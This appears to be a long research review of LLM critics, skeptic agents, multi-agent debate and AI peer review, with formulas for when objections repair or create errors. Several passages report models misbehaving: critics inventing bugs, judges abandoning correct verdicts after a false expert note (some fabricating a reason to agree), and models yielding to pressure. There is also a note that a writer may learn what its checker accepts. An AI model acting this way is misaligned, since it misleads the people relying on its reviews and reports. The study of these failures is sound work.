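### Errors found and errors invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI encountered a trade-off between catching errors and inventing them. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

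The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could make the system write longer or shorter critiques by changing how it searched among possible ones. When it wrote longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones, because they could reject its bad objections.

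Where to set this trade-off depends on the costs. Suppose that catching a real error is worth $B$ and that an unnecessary objection costs $C$. The skeptic should object when its probability $p$ that the claim is wrong satisfies

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If catching a real error does four times as much good as an unnecessary check does harm, the skeptic should object to anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Many of its objections will then be mistaken, which is acceptable as long as someone checks them before changing the text. If the author accepts every objection without checking, a mistaken one does much more harm, and the skeptic should object less often.

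Newer training methods discourage critics from inventing errors. In *RLAC* (2025), one model writes a short biography and a critic names one fact in it that is probably wrong. An external checker compares that fact with Wikipedia. Training rewards the critic if the fact is wrong and the writer if it is right, so the critic gains nothing by making up an error. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the number of wrong facts fell from 12.0 to 3.0, while the number of right ones rose from 22.5 to 24.3. A rival method that checks every fact left 3.8 wrong facts and called the checker 5.7 times as often.

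The result is encouraging, but the same kind of checker supplied both the training rewards and the final score, so some of the gain may come from the writer learning what that checker accepts. The figures also describe only the trained writer. They don't include the critic's recall or false-alarm rate, and the critic is not used after training.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, 2026) reward a critic when its advice works for the model that has to follow it. They first kept the draft and the revising model fixed and replaced a small critic with a larger one. A judge model rated the larger critic's comments higher when it read them on their own, but the revised texts improved hardly any more than with the small critic. Keeping the comments fixed and using a larger revising model helped considerably.

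They then trained a critic with 8 billion parameters. A judge model scored whether each comment identified a real weakness, whether the author followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. On creative writing and research reports, the trained critic did better than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. The rewards in *RLAC* are more relevant to fact-checking than these scores, because an external source confirms each error. A judge model's rating of whether a report has improved is weaker evidence, especially about caveats, which judge models handle badly.

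### Shared blind spots

Adding more skeptics raises recall less when they tend to miss the same errors. If two skeptics each find 60% of the errors independently, together they should find $1-0.4^2 = 84\%$, and eight should find practically everything. But if no available model can find 6 of the 20 errors, and each skeptic independently finds each of the other 14 with probability 6/7, then one skeptic still finds 12 errors on average, while two find 13.7 and eight find 14.

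Meanwhile, the false alarms accumulate. If each skeptic independently objects to 5% of the 180 right claims, one skeptic makes 9 wrong objections, two make about 18 and eight make about 61. The eighth skeptic finds almost nothing new but still adds several mistakes for the leader to sort out. (If the models share their false alarms too, the total grows more slowly.)

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far more than 350 models share mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models with the same provider or architecture. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which is worrying for report pipelines.

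Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task close to citation checking, namely deciding whether one text supports another. Nine strong models from seven families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula for averages shows how this can happen. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, their average is worth

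$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 gives two effective votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.3.

Models may make the same mistakes even without shared training. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that most of the tendency to fail together disappeared after adjusting for question difficulty. The median agreement measure fell from 0.498 to a residual correlation of −0.018. Which models failed together also had almost nothing to do with which companies made them, and this fits poorly with the provider effect that Kim, Garg and colleagues report. Zinner's study comes from a small research outfit and lacks independent confirmation, so it deserves less weight. Its explanation is plausible, though, and if some errors are hard for every model to catch,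 better evidence might expose them when a skeptic from another company wouldn't.

### Eight reviewers of 1,404 papers

The largest test of a panel of skeptics on whole documents is *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026). Wei, Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the human reviews and the conferences' decisions.

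Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But even combined, the eight models missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and together they scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans.

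Missing 33 to 47% isn't bad in itself. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, a single GPT review covered 52% of the concerns that humans had raised about ICLR papers, while another human reviewer covered 27%. The studies used different papers and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a panel of eight may catch little more than one good model.

Discussion didn't help either. The models agreed more as they went through rebuttal, discussion and a final decision, but they kept their shared errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that reading one another's reviews brought their ratings closer to each other but not to human ratings. It also describes an experiment on the leader's role, in which nine models made the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of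 papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews.

The comparison favours human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same reviews. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard more generally, since they overlook errors and raise mistaken objections. The main measure of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only the models had noticed. If all eight models correctly rated a paper higher than its reviewers did, this would count as a shared error in the study.

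A model's ratings can also agree with those of humans even when it detects very few errors. *PRAIB* (2026) found that ratings by OpenReviewer, a small model trained on conference reviews, fit reasonably well into a human panel. But in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, OpenReviewer-8B found fewer than 2% of the planted errors. It had apparently learned to give the scores reviewers give, but not to find the faults that lead to those scores.

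Some researchers even think AI reviews are now better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct. Li objects that one of those measures was another AI's judgement, which may share the reviewer's preferences, and that the editors who also judged the reviews had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. *LitReview Arena* (2026) gives the first objection some support, because its two judge models agreed with each other on literature reviews even on qualities where they disagreed with experts.

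The study by Wei and colleagues is good evidence that different models make similar judgements, but weaker evidence about how many true faults they miss. A team that adds skeptics to a report pipeline should worry about both the similarity and the missed faults.

### What access to sources changes

A skeptic that has only the draft can check it for contradictions and compare it with what the model learned in training. But if the draft cites a page for a three-month certification process, and the page also lists six months of required tests, the skeptic has to open the page to find the error.

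This helped Skepthical find 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers, but its logs show that it never did. With the detailed prompt, it did write and run scripts to check calculations, and it found 12 percentage points more numerical errors and 16 points more mathematical errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did without tools. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts. Because a skeptic with access to sources may not read them, a designer who wants it to do so should make that a required step.

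In machine learning, however, Skepthical had no advantage on citations. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew that literature well. General knowledge could reveal 14 of the 45 planted citation errors there, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. A report on Portuguese filter regulations is more like the astrophysics papers, and may be even harder to check, because few models will have learned the details.

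Sources can also lead a skeptic to raise false alarms. In the water-filter example, the skeptic disputed the rival's 30% share on the basis of an outdated trade article. More evidence helps most when the skeptic also checks which source is newer or more authoritative. Otherwise, it may raise a wrong objection with citations behind it, which an author will find harder to reject than an unsupported one.

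### Telling an agent to disagree

If skeptics built on similar models reach similar judgments, a designer might tell one of them to disagree. Instructions do affect how many errors a model finds. According to *FLAWS* (2025), Liu and Shah found in 2023 that language models were poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. In the planted-error test, the detailed prompt raised recall by 17 to 40 percentage points for Claude and Gemini, but in machine learning it also raised the share of false objections for all three models. That prompt told the models what to check and how, which is different from telling them to take the opposite side.

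Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used persona vectors instead of instructions to change a model's tendency to agree with users. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, calculated by comparing the model's responses in a role with its responses as an ordinary assistant. Adding the vector while the model runs pushes it towards the role. The researchers tested Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate vectors on the models Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. In each test item, the model read a user's opinion on a philosophical question and chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion.

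Before the change, Gemma picked the user's answer 60% of the time and Qwen 84%. The three roles reduced this preference 68% as much as a vector made specifically to reduce flattery on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen. Random vectors of the same size also reduced it on Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. A role's name also didn't reliably predict its effect. Adding the Scientist or Contrarian vector made Gemma less agreeable, but subtracting either one made Qwen less agreeable.

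A model that agrees less may contradict everything, including the truth. Kelkar and colleagues checked this with eight true and eight false factual claims. Under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16, as it had without them, while the Devil's Advocate vector left three cases unresolved. This is reassuring but very limited evidence, because zero false alarms on eight true claims is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 31%, and the claims were easy, such as whether water is an element. The experiment measured agreement with opinions and didn't test whether a skeptical persona finds more errors in a report.

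Wei and colleagues tested six remedies closer to what a pipeline needs, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Telling a model not to conform may change its rating, but it gives the model no new information about the paper.

Assigned disagreement has had mixed results in experiments with people. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people generally made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they received only the expert's advice. So an objection can be useful even if the person making it doesn't believe it. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that group members who sincerely held a minority view prompted more and better ideas than assigned devil's advocates did. A group can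 dismiss a devil's advocate as playing a part, and the advocate has less reason to keep thinking about the problem after the first round.

These studies measured human decisions and ideas, so they are only suggestive evidence about language models finding false claims. The closest thing to sincere dissent in a pipeline is an agent that researches the question separately, before it sees the draft, and comes to a different conclusion. The bearish researcher in TradingAgents, by contrast, has to argue against every stock. But separate work doesn't guarantee different conclusions. The models in the study by Wei and colleagues wrote their first reviews independently and still overlooked many of the same weaknesses.

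## When objections correct errors and when they create them

Suppose that a share $p$ of a draft's claims are right before review. With repair rate $r$ and harm rate $h$, accuracy after review is

$$p' = p(1-h) + (1-p)r.$$

Review raises accuracy only if it repairs more claims than it spoils, which means $(1-p)r > ph$, or

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of right claims to wrong ones. If a draft has nine right claims for every wrong one, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate. The table shows how quickly this requirement gets stricter as drafts become more accurate, assuming review repairs half of all errors.

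| Claims right before review | Right claims per wrong claim | Harm rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A 200-claim report that is 97% correct has six errors. If a review fixes three of them but introduces errors into three of the 194 correct claims, the report is no more accurate than before.

Solving the same condition for $p$ gives a break-even accuracy,

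$$p^* = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

Review improves drafts below $p^*$ and damages drafts above it. If a skeptic has 60% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the author accepts every objection and always makes the right correction when the objection is right, then $r$ is 60%, $h$ is 5% and $p^*$ is about 92%. If the author instead acts on 90% of the same skeptic's right objections and only 20% of its wrong ones, $r$ falls to 54% but $h$ falls to 1%, and $p^*$ rises to about 98%. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives this result for any outside check that accepts good edits more often than bad ones, with $p^*$ approaching 100% as the check lets through fewer bad edits.

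The same paper extends the condition to repeated rounds. If both rates stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to $p^*$:

$$p_{t+1} - p^* = (1-r-h)(p_t - p^*).$$

With a 50% repair rate and a 5% harm rate, $p^*$ is 91%. A draft that starts at 70% rises to 82% after one round and 87% after two, while a draft that starts at 97% falls to 94% and then 92%. A review loop tuned on poor drafts can therefore make good ones less accurate, and more rounds lower their accuracy further.

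Repair rates probably aren't constant, because the easy errors get fixed first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) asked models to correct their own answers to 500 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5, which got 66% right at first, corrected 26.8% of its errors. A DeepSeek model that got 94% right corrected only 16.7%, or about five of thirty. The gap may be chance given so few errors, but it fits the expectation that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to catch. Better drafts would then have lower repair rates and also need a higher ratio of repair to harm.

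### Measured repair and harm rates

Questions with known answers let researchers count repairs and harms directly. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) built a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reads both answers and gives the final one. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet (the paper gives the version as 3.5 in one place and 4 in another).

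Barrak's "repair rate" and "harm rate" are shares of all cases, so they don't fit the formula as they stand. But the counts behind them match AGIEval, a set of 263 questions from standardised exams, and together with the final accuracies they give the rates for each critic:

| Critic | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
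| GPT-4o | 41 of 134 | 7 of 655 | 31% | 1.1% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet | 16 of 68 | 10 of 458 | 24% | 2.2% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 of 85 | 2 of 704 | 25% | 0.3% | 99% |

All three critics raised accuracy because the answers they received were only 83 to 89% right, but Claude's margin was thin. At the same rates of repair and harm, it would have lowered the accuracy of any executor that was more than 92% right. The critics reviewed different mixtures of executors, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Two spoiled answers are also too few to estimate Gemini's harm rate precisely. Each critic in this pipeline also gives its own answer, so some repairs may come from solving the question again rather than from finding a fault.

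The paper's comparison between pipelines and single models is less convincing. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 43.7% on AGIEval, but as a planner it was right 59.5% of the time before any other agent had contributed. Claude's score rose from 58.2% to 86.6% in the same comparison. Something other than teamwork, perhaps the wording of the prompts, must explain those gains.

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, so each agent is both an author and a skeptic. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of the same model debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds, with a majority vote before and after. In one run of GLM-4.6 on 200 questions, the first vote was right on 152 and wrong on 48. Debate corrected 5 of the 48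 wrong answers (a repair rate of 10.4%) and changed 6 of the 152 right answers to wrong ones (a harm rate of 3.9%). Accuracy fell from 76% to 75.5% even though the repair rate was 2.6 times the harm rate, because the first vote had 3.2 right answers for every wrong one.

Debate did far better in a larger set of 6,525 runs with open models. It corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 right ones, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Low initial accuracy may explain the better result. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose first votes were right only 51% and 45% of the time. According to the formula, at 50% accuracy the repair rate has to be only slightly higher than the harm rate for debate to help. Good results from weak models are therefore little evidence that debate helps strong ones.

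Agents' revision rates are also a poor guide to how often debate creates errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but debate turned 8.5% of Llama's correct majorities wrong, compared with 2.2% of Sonnet's.

Raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to medium made debate less likely to spoil a right majority (2.2% of cases, down from 3.1%) but also less likely to correct a wrong one (12%, down from 16%). In other cases, much of the benefit came from problems on which the agents started without a majority. On hard mathematics problems, three agents using a reasoning model based on Llama lost 72 right majorities and corrected only 22 wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 78% to 81%. They had started without a majority on 207 problems, and at least 91 of those ended with the right answer.

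*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate on a task closer to a skeptic's. Small models of up to 14 billion parameters judged whether a solution to a problem was right, given the reference answer. Three agents gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. Every configuration did worse than its best member working alone. The smallest loss was 0.7 percentage points, and the best team of different models lost 3.3.

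Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but wrong critique persuaded agents to drop correct verdicts. The accuracy figures fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because they show only the net effect of errors corrected and errors introduced. Qwen3-4B was already right 87.8% of the time alone, so debate could raise accuracy only by correcting wrong verdicts at more than seven times the rate it overturned correct ones. Agents also have little to discuss when the verdict is yes or no, and these results may not carry over to objections that point to a particular sentence and source.

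### Evidence and mere pressure

An author may change a claim because an objection contains new information or just because someone objected. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured these two kinds of change separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a passage supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's opinion.

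| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a reference note | Wrong answers corrected by the same text as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers when pressed without evidence more often than they corrected wrong ones when shown the evidence. With an author like that, the report's accuracy would depend heavily on whether the skeptic's objections were right. The last column suggests that, in a hand-off, the skeptic should give the author the source itself instead of restating it as an opinion. If the skeptic writes "I think certification takes nine months", the author may give the point less weight than it would give the page itself.

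These models are small, but stronger ones with tools to check the facts can also give in to pressure. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, that decided whether another agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added one sentence falsely telling them that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

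In 67 to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. The Claude judges were also more likely to give in on cases where they took more steps, but harder cases may cause both the longer investigation and the reversal, so this doesn't show that investigating made them more likely to give in. Two smaller judges more often stopped searching early or made up a reason to agree.

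A note stating that an error was present influenced Sonnet 4.6 much more than one asking it to check for an error. Confident notes had more effect than tentative ones, and notes from a domain expert had more effect than those from an earlier language-model judge, although notes asserting an error had a substantial effect whatever their source. Even a note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to persuade the judges to fail good work than to pass bad work. This bias is a concern in a pipeline with a skeptic agent, because the skeptic's job is to report failures.

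### Criticising the reasoning or asserting an error

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, compared asking a model "Are you sure?" with critiquing its reasoning. They used questions that a model gets wrong if it confuses correlation with causation. The critique might point out, for example, that the model had overlooked a common cause of two events. Among answers known to be wrong, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% after the question and 91% after the critique, while GPT-5.2 corrected 25% and 78%.

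Those figures overstate the critique's benefit because it drew on the benchmark's own explanation, told the model that its answer was incorrect, and was tested only on wrong answers. A skeptic doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. Chang and Geng measured harm separately. The critique made GPT-4 Turbo abandon 0.5% of its right answers and GPT-5.2 abandon 8%, while the bare question made GPT-5.2 abandon 20%.

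GPT-5.2 started with 96.3% of its answers right. If a skeptic challenged every answer, the formula gives a fall in accuracy to about 78% with the bare question and about 91% with the critique. The same critique would raise GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 87.5% to about 98%, because that model started lower and changed correct answers less often.

Most of the harm came from the words "you were incorrect". When a judge model wrote the critique without knowing the answer and didn't say the answer was wrong, neither model abandoned a right answer in about 300 tests. GPT-4 Turbo still corrected 56% of its wrong answers. Zero in 300 is consistent with a harm rate of up to 1%, and even at that rate the critiques would fix more answers than they spoiled unless the model's initial accuracy was above about 98%. This version corrects fewer errors than the one that told models they were incorrect, but the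 overall trade-off is much better.

The content of the critique mattered less for the newer model. In a larger test, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 59% of its errors after a causal critique and 53% after one of the same length and structure without causal terms. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 70% and 75%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.2 also corrected 53% of its errors after the bare question, compared with 25% in the smaller test, so the rates depend heavily on the questions. The finding that asserting an error does harm is more useful for report writing, and it agrees with what Brown and colleagues saw in judges with tools.

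### When resistance blocks true corrections

Telling the author not to defer can reduce harmful reversals, but it can also reduce helpful ones. Brown and colleagues added a line warning Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5% of the verdicts that had been right, and helpful reversals fell from 30% to 12% of the verdicts that had been wrong. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion cut harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%, and helpful ones from 30% to 19%.

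Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. In most of the others, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right, so losing a correction did not always mean losing good judgment. A claim corrected for a bad reason is still correct, so this distinction doesn't affect a report's accuracy.

Whether such a warning improves accuracy depends on how often the skeptic's objections are right. In this experiment, the warning prevented 13 harmful reversals for every 100 wrong notes and 18 helpful ones for every 100 right notes. If an author responded to objections in the same way, the warning would raise accuracy only when fewer than about 42% of the objections were right. It would help with a good draft, where most objections are false alarms, but reduce accuracy on a poor one. The exact threshold is uncertain, because an author may respond to a detailed objection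 differently from how a judge responds to a one-line verdict.

Training has the same problem. Ma and colleagues trained their four models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors 54 points less often when it received evidence in a reference note. This trade-off was common but not universal. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made that model both less likely to give in to pressure and more responsive to evidence. Training for both goals at once helped, but for each model, the two still didn't improve together on one to three of the four question sets.

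Part of the reason may be that models use many of the same neurons to give in under pressure and to accept evidence. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour. On one set of questions, the two groups shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. An intervention that weakens one behaviour is therefore likely to weaken the other. Larger models may separate the two better, but the results for Sonnet 4.6 suggest that the problem remains.

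### Debate and self-correction since 2023

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that models reasoned better and made fewer factual errors when several copies debated. The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The two results are compatible, since a debating agent receives other agents' answers. Together they encouraged the view that a second agent can correct errors that a model would miss when reviewing its own work.

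*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that if a model improves its answer after a search or a failed software test, the improvement doesn't show that it could have recognised the mistake alone. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains from correction both with and without external sources, but the gains were steadier with them. The negative result from 2023 also has limits. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors partway through models' reasoning and found that they often recovered within the same answer, even if they hadn't been trained as reasoning models. As in the tests of skeptics, though, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

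Newer experiments disagree about whether other agents help at all. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that revised their own answers in isolation, and with a single agent told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify the result. These are the scores on hard general-knowledge questions:

| Model | One ordinary answer | One longer answer | Revision in isolation, three rounds | Debate, three rounds |
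|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral | 53.7% | 70.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama | 46.0% | 46.7% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate was worse than both alternatives for all three models. It also used 13 to 28 times as many tokens as the longer answer. Part of the longer answer's advantage may come from its prompt, which the ordinary answer didn't get.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in September 2026. When every tie counted as a wrong answer, agents that saw only their own earlier answer were 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than agents that debated. But agents working alone tie more often. When ties received partial credit for the chance of guessing right, the agents working alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Reading other agents' answers mostly helped the panel settle on one answer, which matters in a vote but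 much less in a report.

### Debate against a vote

A debate among five agents starts with five answers, and simply taking the most common one may already beat a single agent. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated this effect from the discussion. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after the agents had debated. The average scores were:

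| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote scored higher than debate and used less computation, since every debate begins by generating the same five answers. Extra rounds of debate lowered the score. For Qwen, though, the whole gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from one set of simple arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six sets. It is therefore fairer to say that debate was no better than voting for Qwen than to say it was worse.

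Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight, and then adds one to an answer's weight each time an agent gives it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. If all five agents hold the same belief, they will on average give three right answers and two wrong ones. The agent's weights become 6 and 4, and its belief is still 60%. In general,

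$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1} \mid \text{beliefs at round } t\,] = b_t,$$

where $b_t$ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round $t$. A process with this property is called a martingale. Individual debates can drift towards truth or error, but on average the repairs and harms cancel. The agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat over the rounds, as this predicts.

This result depends on the assumption that agents count one another's answers without judging the arguments behind them. An agent that recognises a good argument, or opens the source that a skeptic cites, will correct more errors than it creates. The result therefore describes debates in which agents don't judge arguments, and experiments are needed to determine whether a particular debate is like that.

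In a further test, the researchers locked every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, which no real system could do. Debate with Qwen then scored about 82 to 84%, well above the vote, which shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon right answers. A realistic version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority, recovered much of the loss from debate but still averaged slightly less than the vote.

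*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests more strictly whether debate justifies its extra computation. It compared three small models debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions but did no better than the vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents repeatedly reread one another's responses. Most corrections came in the first exchange.

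Corrections outnumbered harms in every case in that experiment, so the debates were better than no review. But they didn't help more than spending the same money on voting. Teams of different models were also better at correcting errors, overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes that methods for dividing a token budget often leave out the text that agents read from one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the full cost. If $K$ agents speak in $T$ rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as much as

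$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)s$$

independent answers, where $s$ is the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, three rounds and $s = 0.5$, nine calls cost as much as 15 independent answers.

His review of nine published studies finds that weak comparisons have made multi-agent teams look better than they are. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared when the model could produce several answers and combine them. Across 474 comparisons with these stronger baselines, teams did not beat the baseline 74% of the time and scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The average deficit was only 1.2 points where the studies matched or capped some resource. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these averages don't represent the whole field.

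His own experiment used llama3.1:8b on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Debate also produced more false consensus, which is more worrying. The debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent agents.

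Agents that have all read the same evidence cannot give one another new information, though discussion may still help them use what they have. In a second task, each of five agents therefore saw some facts that favoured a wrong candidate and only part of the evidence for the right one. The agents chose the right candidate 18% of the time when they debated, against 1% when they voted at almost the same cost. Random guessing among the four candidates would have been right 25% of the time, and a single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time at about a thirtieth of the cost. The debating agents rarely mentioned everything they knew. They ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, which may be unusually bad at sharing evidence, but the result favours putting all the evidence in one agent's context whenever it fits.

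An equal-cost comparison is harder to design for reports because they have no single answer to vote on. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a multi-round system with several independent attempts followed by one final call that reads them all. For the water-filter firm, that would mean spending the budget for the skeptic and the revision on extra drafts, then having the leader write the report from the drafts.

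## What review and revision do to whole reports

Whole reports are harder to test than exam questions because an author who revises to answer an objection may damage unrelated passages. Reviewed reports often score higher in experiments that compare only total scores. But when researchers track each point from the draft to the revision, they usually find that the author has also lost some of the draft's correct points.

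### Microsoft's Critique

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report. In March 2026 Microsoft added Critique, which its help page describes as GPT writing the report and Claude reviewing it. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request and whether each key claim has a precise citation. It then writes the improved report itself.

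Claude is therefore both skeptic and leader, so its objections can't get lost in a hand-off between agents. But no other agent can reject a mistaken objection before it changes the text.

Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and shopping. The tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, mostly ones where the user seemed unhappy with an answer. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 39 criteria per rubric, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Critique scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved. The overall gain was statistically significant in every field except academic questions and searches for a single obscure fact.

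Microsoft gave more prominence to its system's 7-point lead over Perplexity's agent, the best system in the original DRACO results. That lead reflects every difference between the two companies' products. The review probably explains less than half of the lead, since no part of the rubric rose by more than 3.33 points when Microsoft added the review.

Even the smaller gain may not come from criticism, because Critique also adds a second model and uses more computation for each report. Changing the model alone can have a large effect. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, as in Microsoft's test, Perplexity's agent scored 7.1 points higher on DRACO after it moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

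Scores also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.2 gave Perplexity's best version 50.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5%. Sonnet also scored two Claude models working alone 10 to 12 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it scored OpenAI's agents slightly lower, so it may favor Claude's style. Microsoft used a GPT judge, so that bias probably doesn't explain Critique's gain. But any judge may reward the tidier structure that Microsoft instructs the reviewer to produce.

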